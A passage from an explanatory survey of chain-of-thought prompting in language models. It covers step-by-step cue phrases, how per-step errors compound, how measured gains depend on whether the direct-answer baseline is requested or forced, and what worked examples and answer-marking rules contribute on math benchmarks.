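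When text-davinci-002 wrote out the steps without seeing worked examples, its accuracy on MultiArith rose from 17.7% to 78.7%. PaLM 540B rose from 25.5% to 66.1% on MultiArith and from 12.5% to 43.0% on GSM8K. As in the experiments with worked examples, accuracy improved little or not at all on problems that need little calculation. It went from 74.6% to 78.0% on SingleEq, which has easy problems, and fell from 72.2% to 69.6% on AddSub, which has only addition and subtraction. Using a slightly different cue for the answer removed the small gain on SingleEq. Small models didn't benefit.

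The phrase contains no information about the problem, so its effect must come from what it leads the model to write. Kojima and colleagues tried 16 phrases on MultiArith, and the results fit this explanation well.

| Opening phrase | Accuracy on MultiArith (%) |
|---|---|
| Let's think step by step. | 78.7 |
| First, | 77.3 |
| Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps. | 72.2 |
| Let's think | 57.5 |
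| The answer is after the proof. | 45.7 |
| Don't think. Just feel. | 18.8 |
| Let's think step by step but reach an incorrect answer. | 18.7 |
| *No phrase (direct answer)* | 17.7 |
| Abrakadabra! | 15.5 |
| By using the fact that the earth is round, | 9.3 |

The single word "First," did almost as well as "Let's think step by step", presumably because a text that begins with "First," tends to continue as a list of steps. Irrelevant remarks did no better than no phrase. With 600 questions, a score of 78.7% is uncertain by about 3 points either way, which is too uncertain to show which of the top two phrases is better. The 20-point drop from the best phrase to "Let's think" is much too large to be chance.

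Later models are less sensitive to the wording of the request. Sprague and colleagues tried four common phrases with Llama 3.1 8B on seven test sets and found very little difference between them on average. Ariel and colleagues reworded the phrase four ways for their 29 small open-weight models and compared the models in pairs. On GSM8K, the rewording changed which model gained more from step-by-step working in only 1.7% of pairs. These models have had far more training on step-by-step solutions than text-davinci-002 had, so almost any request for working is enough. Worked examples may not add much to that request either (the section "What worked examples add" covers this).

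### Why steps do not guarantee a right answer

Each step, right or wrong, becomes input to the next. If a model working on the biscuit problem writes 3 ÷ 12 = 0.4, it may then multiply correctly, 20 × 0.4 = 8, and still give an answer that is 3 cups too high.

If a solution has n steps, each step is right with probability p, and a single mistake spoils the answer, the chance of a correct answer is pⁿ. This assumes that mistakes at different steps are independent. A model that gets 98% of its steps right will solve a six-step problem with probability

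0.98⁶ ≈ 0.89.

So a 2% error rate per step becomes an 11% error rate on six-step problems. At 95% accuracy per step, the model would solve 74% of them. Working backwards, if every GSM8K problem took four steps, PaLM's 56.9% accuracy would correspond to getting about 87% of steps right.

Real solutions don't follow the formula exactly, because mistakes tend to cluster in hard problems and a model sometimes corrects an earlier mistake. But the formula does explain why writing out steps can lower accuracy. Steps help when pⁿ is higher than the model's accuracy in answering directly. A small model with a low p does worse when it writes more, and on a one-step problem the extra text has no benefit and adds a few more chances for error.

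Wei and colleagues asked models to join the last letters of the words in a name, so that "Amy Brown" gives "yn". All the exemplars used two-word names. When the exemplars included the steps, PaLM 540B solved almost every two-word name, 94.8% of three-word names and 63.0% of four-word names. With answer-only exemplars, it solved fewer than 8% of two-word names and failed on the longer ones. Writing the steps let the model apply the procedure to names longer than any in the prompt, but its accuracy fell quickly as the names got longer.

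A plausible solution can still be wrong. Wei and colleagues noted that their own method comes with "no guarantee of correct reasoning paths".

### Where steps help

If CoT helps by carrying results from one calculation to the next, it should help a lot in mathematics and little where there is nothing to calculate. To test this, Sprague and colleagues searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers, with a total of 1,218 comparisons. On average, CoT raised accuracy by 14.2 percentage points on tasks that involve manipulating symbols, 12.3 in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. On everything else combined, average accuracy was 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without.

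They then ran 14 models on 20 test sets themselves, without exemplars. Writing out the steps raised average accuracy from 22.6% to 50.2% on the mathematical sets, but only from 74.8% to 75.7% on commonsense questions. Some of the gains outside the mathematical sets also came from mathematics. On MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers many school and university subjects, as much as 95% of CoT's benefit came from questions with an equals sign in the question or the model's reply.

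Later work has found the same pattern. In *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics* (2025), writing a chain of thought changed the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, by between −3 and +1 points on four of five sets of commonsense and story-based puzzles. The model gained 8 points on the fifth set, StrategyQA, whose questions are built to need several steps. On HotpotQA, whose questions combine facts from several Wikipedia passages, Ariel and colleagues found a median gain of only 0.7 points across 29 models.

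Sprague and colleagues also asked which part of a mathematical solution benefits. They divided the work into planning, which means turning the story into a calculation, and execution, which means carrying the calculation out. In one of their GSM8K problems, Courtney counted 48 people at an event, which was 20% more than were there. The plan is to divide 48 by 1.2, and executing it gives 40.

In this experiment, the model wrote its plan as a short Python program, then either answered immediately, worked through the program step by step, or passed it to a Python interpreter. Answering immediately from the plan often produced only a small part of CoT's gain. Working through the plan in writing produced much more, and the interpreter did best in most settings. Sprague and colleagues concluded that CoT mainly helps with execution and is a poor substitute for a calculator when one is available.

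This experiment and the equation-only experiment both found that a plan followed immediately by an answer isn't enough on GSM8K, though they seem to conflict about why. LaMDA often couldn't write a correct plan because it had difficulty turning the story into an equation, whereas the models of 2024 usually wrote a correct plan but had difficulty carrying it out in a single pass. The calculator experiment fits this explanation, because the calculator corrected arithmetic only after PaLM had broken the problem into easy pieces.

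Larger numbers make execution harder even when the model writes out the steps. GSM8K-Hard keeps the GSM8K stories but replaces their numbers with larger ones. GPT-4o's accuracy with CoT was 95.8% on GSM8K and 60.3% on GSM8K-Hard. Its accuracy when answering directly fell from 58.8% to 26.0%.

### What the instruction still adds

Recent models answer far more GSM8K problems correctly without writing out steps than earlier ones did. PaLM 540B, the strongest model of 2022 at direct answers apart from OpenAI's Codex, scored 17.9% even with eight answer-only exemplars. GPT-4o scored 58.8%, and Sprague and colleagues measured 62.2% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Among the 14 models in Sprague's study, Llama 2 7B, the weakest, gained the least on GSM8K from writing out steps, rising from 6.9% to 29.6%. Small models that were good at individual steps but poor at combining them in one pass gained the most,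 about 67 points. The strongest models gained 34 to 40 points, because they already got many answers right directly and had little room to improve above 96%.

By late 2026 that trend has gone much further among the strongest models. Qwen4-Max lost only 6.1 points on GSM8K when Ariel and colleagues cut its answers short, so a model that strong can apparently do most grade-school problems in a few forward passes. On competition mathematics, where the calculations are longer, the same cut lowered its score by 16 points. Writing out the steps now helps mostly on harder problems.

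Smaller models still depend on steps for school problems. Ariel and colleagues tested eight small open-weight models that have a switch for built-in reasoning, seven of them from the Qwen family. With the switch off, average accuracy on GSM8K was:

- 43.1% when the researchers began the answer and cut it off after a few words
- 56.6% when the prompt asked for only the final answer
- 95.5% when the prompt included "Let's think step by step"

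With built-in reasoning switched on, accuracy was 84.6%. This was lower than with the simple phrase, mainly because 11.4% of replies hit a length limit and replies without an answer counted as wrong. Models that rarely hit the limit did about as well with built-in reasoning as with the phrase.

The instruction to think step by step therefore raised these models' accuracy by 39 or 52 points, depending on which direct answer serves as the baseline. A separate section discusses the problems with choosing a baseline. The gain is usually smaller when a user adds the instruction to an ordinary question, because most recent models write out their working anyway. The instruction matters most when something else in the prompt, such as a request for a short reply or answer-only exemplars, would otherwise keep the model from doing so.

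Asking for written steps helps reasoning models least. In a survey of published claims, Ariel and colleagues cite a 2025 report by Meincke and colleagues that found a negligible benefit for these models and a larger one for older and smaller models without built-in reasoning. More elaborate instructions may even make results worse. *You Don't Need Prompt Engineering Anymore* (2025) compared plain step-by-step prompting with a version that added rules about how to reason. The rules helped GPT-4o, but GPT-5 did better with the plain version.

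## How the direct answer is obtained changes the measured gain

The gain from written steps is a model's accuracy when it works step by step minus its accuracy when it answers directly. Direct accuracy is hard to measure because many recent models write out their working even when the prompt asks them not to. Their "direct" answers already include some of the benefit of written steps, so the measured gain is too small.

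Ariel and colleagues tested how much this matters on their 29 small open-weight models, then repeated the experiment on six larger models and on Qwen4-Max with its reasoning mode off.

### Two kinds of direct answer

Every model answered every question under three conditions. The first prompt added "Let's think step by step." The second asked for only the final answer, without working, and a model's accuracy on that prompt is its requested baseline. The third condition, which gives the forced baseline, kept the second prompt, but the researchers wrote the start of the reply, up to the opening of the answer box. They then cut the model off after at most 16 more tokens, which is enough for a number but rarely for a solution.

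The questions included the whole GSM8K test set and 398 competition mathematics problems from MATH-500. Every model received the same 24 prompt templates under all three conditions, so an awkward layout would affect both conditions in any comparison.

In one MATH-500 question, Remmy wants to divide 10 by 2/3 and needs to know what number to multiply 10 by. When the prompt asked for only the answer, a mid-sized Qwen model still explained that dividing by a fraction means multiplying by its reciprocal, and used 84 tokens. When the researchers started the reply with an open answer box, the model filled in 10 × 3/2, which is wrong because the answer is just 3/2. With the step-by-step prompt, it used 218 tokens and answered correctly. The answer-only reply was closer to the step-by-step reply than to the one that began with the box, because it included reasoning.

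Most published gains were measured against a direct answer that left the model free to write out its reasoning. Ariel and colleagues collected claims that a prompting method helps some models more than others, and found 20 that used a direct answer as the baseline. Only four constrained that answer, usually by ending the prompt with a cue such as "The answer is", as Kojima and colleagues did when they measured a gain of about 30 points on GSM8K. Of the other 16, six asked for the answer alone, six posed the question with no instruction about showing work, and four gave examples that showed only answers. Whether those 16 results are wrong depends on how often the models wrote out their reasoning anyway.

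### How often models write working anyway

Ariel and colleagues call a requested answer long if it exceeds 16 tokens, the limit in the forced condition. A model's w is the share of its requested answers that are long. Across models, w averaged 43% on both GSM8K and MATH-500, and on GSM8K it ranged from 0% to 100%. Calculating w doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because it depends only on the length of the replies.

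Length is an imperfect sign of reasoning. A language model checked 2,525 of the requested answers for at least one step that the question didn't already state, and it agreed with two human raters about as well as they agreed with each other. At most 1% of the short answers contained such a step, so the cutoff misses very little reasoning. But only 63% of the long GSM8K answers did, and most of the rest restated the question or added other text. Since 43% of the requested GSM8K answers were long, roughly a quarter of them all contained reasoning (0.43 × 0.63 ≈ 0.27).

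In an independent study, *Thinking Inertia*, Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) switched off the thinking mode of several models and told them to give the final answer without any reasoning. On GSM8K, three sizes of the same model family responded very differently from one another.

| Model | Replies containing only the answer (%) | Accuracy when told to give only the answer (%) | Accuracy when told to think step by step (%) | Apparent gain (points) |
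|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 0.0 | 90.0 | 90.1 | 0.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 93.2 | 44.4 | 94.2 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 0.5 | 96.2 | 95.6 | −0.6 |

The last column shows a 50-point gain from written steps for the middle model and none for the other two, which almost never followed the instruction to answer without working. When Lei and colleagues began the answer for all three models and marked only the contents of the first box, accuracy on a mix of GSM8K and harder competition problems was 18.6%, 33.6% and 40.7%, in order of size. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 did follow the instruction on every GSM8K question, and its accuracy was 22.7 points lower than with no instruction about working.

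Models began writing out steps without being asked before they had thinking modes. *How well do Large Language Models perform in Arithmetic tasks?* (2023) gave ChatGPT bare arithmetic expressions after the word "Calculate:" and found that it answered easy ones directly but wrote out the steps for long ones. Overall accuracy was 74% with this prompt and 66% when a request for steps was added. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) found that models from December 2023 usually answered logic questions with just "True" or "False", while models from 2024 wrote about a hundred times as many tokens in reply to the same plain prompt.

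Unprompted reasoning can also distort comparisons of few-shot prompts. Ramji and Ramji (2024), in *Inductive Linguistic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on translation puzzles in rare languages. It scored 56% with examples alone and 45% when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. They attribute this largely to GPT-4 writing out its reasoning in both cases, which means the examples-only condition also used chain of thought.

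Switching off a model's thinking mode doesn't guarantee a direct answer. *Demystifying Hybrid Thinking* (2025) reports that reasoning often leaks into the mode that is supposed to omit it. A training recipe designed to stop the leak cut the average reply on MATH-500 from 1,085 to 585 tokens, still far longer than a final answer alone.

### Converting one gain into the other

If w measures how much reasoning the requested baseline contains, it should also predict how much of the gain disappears. Let C be a model's accuracy with step-by-step working, R its accuracy on the requested baseline and F its accuracy on the forced baseline. Suppose that long requested answers are as accurate as step-by-step answers to the same questions, and that short ones are as accurate as forced answers.

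Asking for steps then gains nothing on the share w of questions that the model already answers at length. On the remaining share, 1 − w, it gains the difference between step-by-step and forced accuracy. If that difference is about the same on those questions as on the whole test, the average over all questions is

C − R ≈ w × 0 + (1 − w) × (C − F) = (1 − w)(C − F).

The gain over the requested baseline is about (1 − w) times the gain over the forced baseline. Ariel and colleagues call this product the corrected gain.

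Qwen4-Max fits the formula well. On MATH-500, it gained 16.0 points from step-by-step working over the forced baseline. When the prompt asked for only the answer, it still gave long answers to 79% of the questions, so the formula predicts a gain over the requested baseline of 0.21 × 16.0 ≈ 3.4 points. The measured gain was 2.7 points, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 3.9. The gain was therefore about 3 points or 16, depending on how the researchers obtained the direct answer.

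On GSM8K its gains were only 1.4 and 6.1 points, because it got 90.2% of the questions right even when the researchers forced a direct answer. With w at 76%, the formula gives a gain of 0.24 × 6.1 ≈ 1.5 points.

The formula works less well for the small models. On GSM8K, counting correct answers in any format, the panel averaged 81.1% with steps, 35.1% on the requested baseline and 25.5% on the forced one. Multiplying the 55.6-point gain over the forced baseline by 0.57 gives about 32 points, well short of the 46-point gain over the requested baseline. This is a rough check, because it multiplies averages over very different models. The shortfall probably arises because more than a third of the panel's long GSM8K answers contained no reasoning step, so they count towards w without being any more accurate. All the long Qwen4-Max answers that the judge read contained a reasoning step.

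A longer cutoff would probably suit GSM8K better. When Ariel and colleagues used the formula to predict which of two models gains more over the requested baseline, it got 48 of the 406 pairs wrong with a 16-token cutoff, 21 with 32 tokens and 19 with 64. The cutoff made little difference on MATH-500. Long requested answers on MATH-500 were right 38.0% of the time, compared with 46.9% for step-by-step answers and 17.7% for forced answers to the same questions, so the assumption that long answers are as good as step-by-step ones is only approximately true.

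### Rewording the request

The comparisons so far are between models that differ in many ways besides w. A stronger test is to vary how often a single model writes working and see whether its accuracy changes too. Ariel and colleagues wrote four versions of the sentence that asks for only the final answer and ran GSM8K again with each, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged.

For 13 of the 29 models, w differed by at least 20 percentage points between the versions. All 13 were more accurate on the requested baseline under the wordings that produced more long answers, while their forced accuracy hardly changed. Since the questions, the models and nearly all of the prompt were the same, this is good evidence that the working itself raises the requested baseline.

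The wording of the request for a direct answer can also change a published gain considerably. Averaged over the panel, accuracy on GSM8K was between 6.8 and 17.8 points higher when a direct answer was requested than when it was forced, depending on the wording. Rewording the request changed which of two models gained more in 13% of pairs when gains were measured from the requested baseline, and in 1% when they were measured from the forced baseline.

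Two other wordings were more extreme. When the prompt did not mention working, w was 100% on GSM8K, and the two baselines disagreed about which model gained more in half of all pairs, the rate expected by chance. When the prompt prohibited showing any working under any circumstances, a third of the answers were still long.

Results for Llama 3.1 8B show how much the prompt matters. When Ariel and colleagues asked it for direct answers on GSM8K, 27% of its answers were long. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, told the same model to give only the answer, and its direct replies averaged about one token. Its accuracy was 9%, roughly half the 18.5% that Sprague and colleagues measured for its direct answers. With steps, it scored 85% in both Sprague's study and Mehrafarin and Konstas's. The prompts and marking rules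 may have differed in other ways, but the comparison suggests that step-by-step accuracy is much more stable than direct-answer accuracy.

### Which model gains more

Because w varies so much between models, working in the requested baseline shrinks some models' gains more than others and changes their order. Ariel and colleagues compared the gains of each pair of models over the requested baseline and over the forced baseline. Which model gained more depended on the baseline for 20% of pairs on GSM8K and 21% on MATH-500.

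Chance differences between prompts don't account for these reversals. Changing the template but not the baseline reversed the order of 4% to 8% of model pairs. The reversals also weren't limited to models with nearly equal gains. On MATH-500, 50 of the 314 pairs whose gains differed by more than 5 points under both baselines changed order.

Four of the larger models show how the reversals happen. These are their results on GSM8K, again counting correct answers in any format.

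| Model | w (%) | Requested (%) | Forced (%) | With steps (%) | Gain over requested | Gain over forced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41 | 56.4 | 34.5 | 95.1 | 38.8 | 60.6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 0.3 | 56.5 | 56.2 | 96.8 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | 0.3 | 40.2 | 51.2 | 97.0 | 56.8 | 45.8 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 10 | 71.2 | 69.2 | 97.0 | 25.8 | 27.8 |

Llama and Mistral Large appear to benefit about equally from chain-of-thought prompting when the baseline prompt asks for a direct answer. But Llama often wrote out its working in that baseline, and Mistral Large almost never did. When both models were prevented from writing out their working, Llama's accuracy dropped by 22 points and Mistral Large's stayed the same. Measured against this second baseline, Llama's gain is 20 points larger than Mistral Large's.

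This affects the question of whether stronger models benefit more from writing out steps. On GSM8K, the gain over the requested baseline tended to fall by 0.32 points for each additional point of baseline accuracy, while the gain over the forced baseline tended to rise by 0.34. Neither trend is clearly different from zero, but the two trends clearly differ from each other. On MATH-500, the gain over the requested baseline grew with model size in seven of eight families of otherwise similar models, while the gain over the forced baseline did so in only four. The choice of baseline can therefore change which models appear to benefit more, even without counting errors.

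The choice of baseline can also affect which models are chosen for step-by-step working. Suppose a company can afford it for only a third of its models and wants to choose those that gain most. If it ranks the models by their gains over the forced baseline but then runs the other models with a simple request for the answer, the chosen models gain 8.8 points less on GSM8K than if it had ranked them by their gains over the requested baseline. The opposite mistake reduced the gain by no more than 3 points on any of the three main test sets.

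### Examples that show only answers

Whether a prompting method helps or hurts can even depend on how the direct answer is obtained. Ariel and colleagues put five example questions, with answers but no working, before each GSM8K question. The examples lowered average accuracy by 5.67 points when the prompt asked for only the answer, but raised it by 2.87 points when the researchers forced the answer.

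The examples had two effects. First, they showed the models what a bare answer looks like, and w fell from 43.7% to 4.0%. Models that stopped writing out their working lost the accuracy it had brought. Second, the examples themselves raised accuracy, and only this benefit remained in the forced condition, where there was almost no working to lose. Little of it can come from neater formatting, because even without examples the strict marking rule missed only 0.4 points' worth of correct forced answers on GSM8K.

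Formatting mattered much more on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of logic and language tasks. The five examples raised requested accuracy by 21.7 points under strict marking, but by only 1.4 points when the scoring program also accepted correct answers in the wrong format.

A report that "five-shot prompting lowers accuracy on GSM8K" could therefore mean only that the examples made the model stop reasoning. Answer-only examples are a poor choice when accuracy matters more than brevity and the model would otherwise show its working. They may help slightly when replies must be only a few tokens long. Worked examples, by contrast, encourage the model to write steps.

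The same result makes some of the older evidence more credible. The 16 unconstrained comparisons include one by Wei and colleagues, whose baseline prompt had eight answer-only examples. If five such examples nearly eliminated working in recent models, eight probably did so in the models of 2022, which were less inclined to write it. The large gains that Wei and colleagues reported on GSM8K are probably close to what they would have found against a baseline that forced direct answers.

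### What each baseline measures

The requested baseline measures how much more accurate replies become when the prompt asks for steps instead of only the answer. A team that plans to use such a prompt should measure this gain, which should be small if the model was already writing steps. The forced baseline is closer to the scientific question of how much written working contributes. A requested answer that contains 3 ÷ 12 = 0.25 is little evidence of whether the model can solve a biscuit problem without writing anything down.

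But forcing an answer changes more than the amount of working. Qwen3.5-122B, in the table above, wrote almost no working under either baseline, yet it was 11 points more accurate when the researchers began its reply for it. The smaller Qwen3.6-35B scored 36.2% on MATH-500 when asked for a direct answer and 50.7% when forced to give one. Opening the answer box evidently helps some models in ways unrelated to reasoning, which makes their gain over the forced baseline look too small.

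Other models perform poorly when the start of the reply is written for them. When Lei and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-V4-Flash left the box empty, never closed it or put something unusable in it in almost a third of its replies. Models can also put working inside the box. One Qwen reply contained 170 + 23 − 20 − 13 = 160, which is a short solution rather than a direct answer. These problems are too rare to explain the whole loss of accuracy, though. On mathematics, average accuracy over four models fell from 83.8% with thinking off and no further instruction to 32.8% with the answer started for them, and only 5.7% of the replies started this way had an unusable first box.

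Forcing a direct answer requires an interface that lets the model continue a half-written reply, which isn't always available. Lei and colleagues left out GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash because they couldn't verify that those models' interfaces allowed it. For flagship models that always think before replying, the gain measured against simply asking for a direct answer is mostly the gain from writing the steps a second time.

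The exact numbers may not hold for other models, prompts or tasks. The figure of one pair in five comes from one collection of models, and resampling those models gives values from about 12% to 33% on GSM8K. The 29 main models are all fairly small, each larger model is the only one of its size, and Qwen4-Max answered only 100 GSM8K questions. All the prompts were in English and told the models to put the answer in a box. Ariel and colleagues held out HotpotQA to check their findings. The baselines still disagreed on 21% of pairs there, but the correction didn't help, because the answers are often long names and length no longer indicates reasoning.

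For school mathematics, estimates of w from 50 questions correlated at 0.99 with those from the full test, so there is little reason to leave w out. A team that doesn't yet know how it will run its models can split a small trial, requesting half the direct answers and forcing the other half. On GSM8K, choosing models from a split trial of 100 questions lost at most 1.8 points on average, whichever baseline the team ended up using, compared with 2.8 for the better of the two unsplit trials.

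## What worked examples add

A worked example puts several kinds of information into the prompt. The solution in the paint exemplar from the first section ends with "The answer is 7", which shows the layout of an answer. It includes working, which makes the model likely to write working too. It finds the amount for one square metre and then multiplies, a method that also solves the biscuit problem. The exemplar also indicates that the next question will be a short story about quantities.

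If worked examples raise accuracy, the cause could be the layout, the written steps or the method they show, and the practical advice depends on which it is. One sentence in the prompt can ask for a layout or for written steps, but a method is harder to convey without an example.

The evidence suggests that worked examples mostly help by showing a model how to lay out its answer and getting it to write steps. They therefore add little on grade-school problems when the prompt already asks for steps, at least for models from about 2024 onwards. The evidence that examples also teach models how to solve the problems is weaker and comes mainly from older or very small models.

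### The gains of 2022

Kojima and colleagues compared two ways of getting a model to write out its steps: the phrase "Let's think step by step" and worked examples. On GSM8K, the phrase raised text-davinci-002's accuracy from 10.4% to 40.7%, while using eight worked examples instead raised it to 48.7%, so the phrase alone produced about four fifths of the gain from the examples. Two worked examples gave 41.3%, practically the same as the phrase. On MultiArith, whose problems are shorter, accuracy was 78.7% with the phrase, 84.8% with two examples and 93.0% with eight.

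Answer format probably explains little of the 8-point gap between "Let's think step by step" and the eight worked examples, because zero-shot CoT already uses a second prompt to extract the answer in the required format. The examples may instead help the model write better steps, choose a better method or anticipate what the questions will be like.

PaLM 540B had a larger gap on GSM8K, scoring 43.0% with the phrase and 56.9% with examples. With self-consistency, it scored 70.1% using the phrase, in Kojima and colleagues' tests, and 74.4% using examples, in the paper that introduced the method. Voting therefore closed about two thirds of the gap. This suggests that much of the benefit of examples for PaLM was to make a correct solution more likely on a single try, since the model could often find one without them.

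#### Examples from the wrong task

Kojima and colleagues also borrowed worked examples from CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, and put them in front of mathematics questions.

| Test set | Direct answer, no examples (%) | Commonsense examples (%) | Step-by-step phrase (%) | Mathematics examples (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQUA-RAT (multiple-choice algebra) | 22.4 | 31.9 | 33.5 | 39.0 |
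| MultiArith (answer is a number) | 17.7 | 27.0 | 78.7 | 88.2 |

Worked examples from CommonsenseQA, which contain no mathematics, gave nearly the same accuracy as the phrase "Let's think step by step" on AQUA-RAT, where guessing among five options would score 20%. On MultiArith they gave far lower accuracy than the phrase. Kojima and colleagues concluded that models use examples mostly to infer the repeated format, since the answers were letters in both CommonsenseQA and AQUA-RAT but numbers in MultiArith.

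That may be right, but the experiment changed two things at once. The commonsense solutions argue from one sentence to the next without calculating. A model that imitated them on MultiArith would write some working, but not the arithmetic that MultiArith needs. The result shows at least that the model imitates the kind of step in the examples, rather than just picking up a general habit of writing steps.

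#### Who wrote the examples, and in what order

Wei and colleagues varied the worked examples they gave LaMDA 137B. Three of the co-authors independently wrote solutions to the same eight questions, and one of them also wrote a more concise set. Three more sets each used eight problems drawn at random from GSM8K's training set, with solutions by paid writers.

| Source of the eight solutions | GSM8K (%) | SVAMP (%) | MAWPS (%) |
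|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only, no working | 6.5 | 29.5 | 43.2 |
| Annotator A (the original set) | 14.3 | 36.7 | 57.9 |
| Annotator B | 15.5 | 35.2 | 58.2 |
| Annotator C | 17.6 | 37.5 | 60.1 |
| Annotator A, terser | 11.1 | 38.7 | 59.6 |
| GSM8K training set, first draw | 12.6 | 32.8 | 53.9 |
| GSM8K training set, second draw | 12.7 | 34.8 | 60.9 |
| GSM8K training set, third draw | 12.6 | 35.6 | 54.2 |

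Every set of worked examples beat the answer-only examples on every test, as Wei and colleagues stress. The size of the gain still depended a good deal on who wrote the worked examples. On GSM8K it was 4.6 points with the terse solutions and 11.1 points with annotator C's.

In the last three rows, examples from GSM8K did slightly worse on GSM8K than the general-purpose set, although they should have given the model the best preview of the test questions. However, Wei and colleagues kept only training problems with solutions of at most two steps, so these examples couldn't show how to organise a long solution.

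The order of the examples made little difference. Over five random orders, the standard deviation on GSM8K was never more than 1 point for any set. Order can matter much more in classification. Wei and colleagues cite earlier work in which reordering the examples moved GPT-3's accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4% on judging whether a review is positive. The gains also generally held when the number of examples changed.

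In one of their preliminary experiments, examples did seem to convey a method. The task was to reverse a list of five items. Two of the authors could not write worked examples that got a model to do it, but a third wrote a set with which the model solved the task perfectly. The way the steps divide up the work can clearly matter when a model has no good procedure of its own. The large models of 2022 evidently already had one for school word problems.

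### Examples with bad reasoning

If a model gets its method from the examples, examples with a wrong method should sharply lower its accuracy. Wang, Min and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Towards Understanding Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, using text-davinci-002 and 800 GSM8K questions. (They are a different team from the Wang and colleagues who proposed self-consistency.) They rewrote the solutions in Wei's eight examples by hand so that the steps no longer led to the answer.

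In one example, Leah has 32 chocolates, her sister has 42, and they eat 35. The proper solution is 32 + 42 = 74 and 74 − 35 = 39. The invalid version reaches the same answer through steps that don't make sense. It starts with the sister having 42 − 32 = 10 more chocolates than Leah, adds 35 to get 45, and subtracts an unexplained 6 to get 39.

They also made versions in which the steps were valid but out of order, or had nothing to do with the question. They made these changes separately to the numbers and to the words around them.

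| What the eight examples contained | GSM8K accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Answers only | 15.4 |
| Valid steps | 48.5 |
| Invalid steps | 39.5 |
| Valid steps, numbers out of order | 35.8 |
| Valid steps, words out of order | 25.8 |
| Valid steps, both out of order | 23.1 |
| Words from an unrelated problem | 32.8 |
| Numbers unrelated to the question | 27.5 |
| Words and numbers both unrelated | 11.0 |

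With invalid examples, the model kept 81% of the accuracy it reached with valid ones, and Wang and colleagues base their main claim on ratios of this kind. But the model already scored 15.4% with answer-only examples, so the fairer measure is how much each kind of example added to that score. Valid examples added 33.1 points and invalid ones added 24.1, or 73% as much. The 9-point difference is not due to chance. Valid and invalid examples led to different outcomes on 196 questions, and the model answered 134 of those correctly with the valid ones.

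So valid reasoning in the examples helped this model, but less than writing out steps did. When a model that had seen only invalid examples answered correctly, its own reasoning was nearly always valid, so it must have already learned the method. The original GPT-3, which had no instruction training, gained little from worked examples in the team's preliminary tests. This is consistent with the other results, because examples can't bring out a skill the model lacks.

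The bottom row shows that relevance matters most. In that row, the solution under the chocolate question is about Patricia's hair and uses different numbers. Accuracy was lower than with answer-only examples, and in 15 of the 20 replies that Wang and colleagues read, the model wrote a solution to an unrelated problem. It had copied the one consistent pattern in the examples, that the solutions were unrelated to their questions.

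None of these changes to the examples had much effect on the performance of Flan-PaLM, a version of PaLM trained directly on step-by-step solutions to such tasks. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that models depend less on the details of examples once they have been trained well on a task. Later models have had far more of this training.

### The scoring fault

Cheng and colleagues tested whether worked examples still help instruction-tuned models. They ran models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, along with Ministral 8B, on all of GSM8K's test questions and on the 5,000 competition problems in a set called MATH. Every prompt, with or without examples, told the model to reason step by step and put its final answer in a box. The experiment therefore measures what examples add when a model is already asked to reason step by step, not when it is asked to answer directly.

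The team found a scoring problem behind the examples' initial apparent benefit. Common evaluation programs, such as OpenCompass, take the last number in a GSM8K reply as the answer. Without examples, a model often puts the right answer in the box and then keeps writing, so the program marks the wrong number.

Cheng and colleagues changed the rule for zero-shot CoT so that the program read the number in the box, which affected the scores for the largest Qwen2.5 model.

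| Prompt and marking on GSM8K | Qwen2.5-72B, instruction-tuned (%) | Qwen2.5-72B, base (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Eight worked examples | 95.75 | 90.52 |
| Zero-shot CoT, last number | 91.58 | 84.69 |
| Zero-shot CoT, number in the box | 95.83 | 90.27 |

The old rule had marked about 56 of the instruction-tuned model's correct replies as wrong. Under that rule, eight examples seemed to add 4.2 points. Under the box rule, zero-shot CoT was ahead by one question out of 1,319. The base model's apparent gain of 5.8 points shrank to a quarter of a point.

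The eight-example scores seem to come from the old marking rule, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. This probably matters little, because the example solutions end with the answer in a box. A model that copies this format writes no later number that the marking program could take as the answer, so the examples had been compensating for a fault in the marking.

Some errors remain under any rule of this kind. Cheng and colleagues found only a handful, such as a model answering "100 cents" where the official answer was 1 dollar, and another writing "2:00" instead of 2.

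A similar problem may explain a strange result in *Evaluating Mathematical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Vats, Min and colleagues, 2026). GPT-4o answered 500 questions on each of 56 topics, and with a step-by-step prompt that included one worked example, it scored exactly 0% on 13 topics. One of the 13 asks whether a number is prime. Random guesses of "True" and "False" would get some of those questions right, so a mismatch between the replies and the marking is a more likely cause than bad mathematics.

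#### Masking the examples

Cheng and colleagues kept the old marking rule and masked the examples in stages to find out which part corrected the layout. They replaced the questions with "xxx", then masked the solutions too, leaving only the closing phrase "So the answer is", and finally masked everything. Accuracy fell at each stage. The closing phrase alone still helped, but masking everything returned accuracy to the uncorrected zero-shot level.

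This is good evidence that the examples' benefit under that rule came from layout, because the program needed the number in the closing phrase. The test can't detect any other benefit, however, because a faulty marking rule determined all the scores.

### Better examples

The eight standard examples are easy and aren't matched to the test question, so better ones might still help. Using the corrected marking, Cheng and colleagues tested random choice and six established methods of choosing eight examples from the training set. Some methods pick the solved problems most similar to the test question, some pick those with the most steps, and others aim for variety.

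In most combinations of model and test set, no way of choosing examples did better than zero-shot CoT, and several did worse. Changing the number of examples didn't alter this. Even choosing similar problems didn't help, though it should help most if examples supply a method, because similar problems often need the same calculation. On GSM8K, choosing the examples with the most steps was 0.2 points ahead with four or six examples, a difference the team put down to chance. On MATH, nearly every way of choosing examples did worse than zero-shot CoT.

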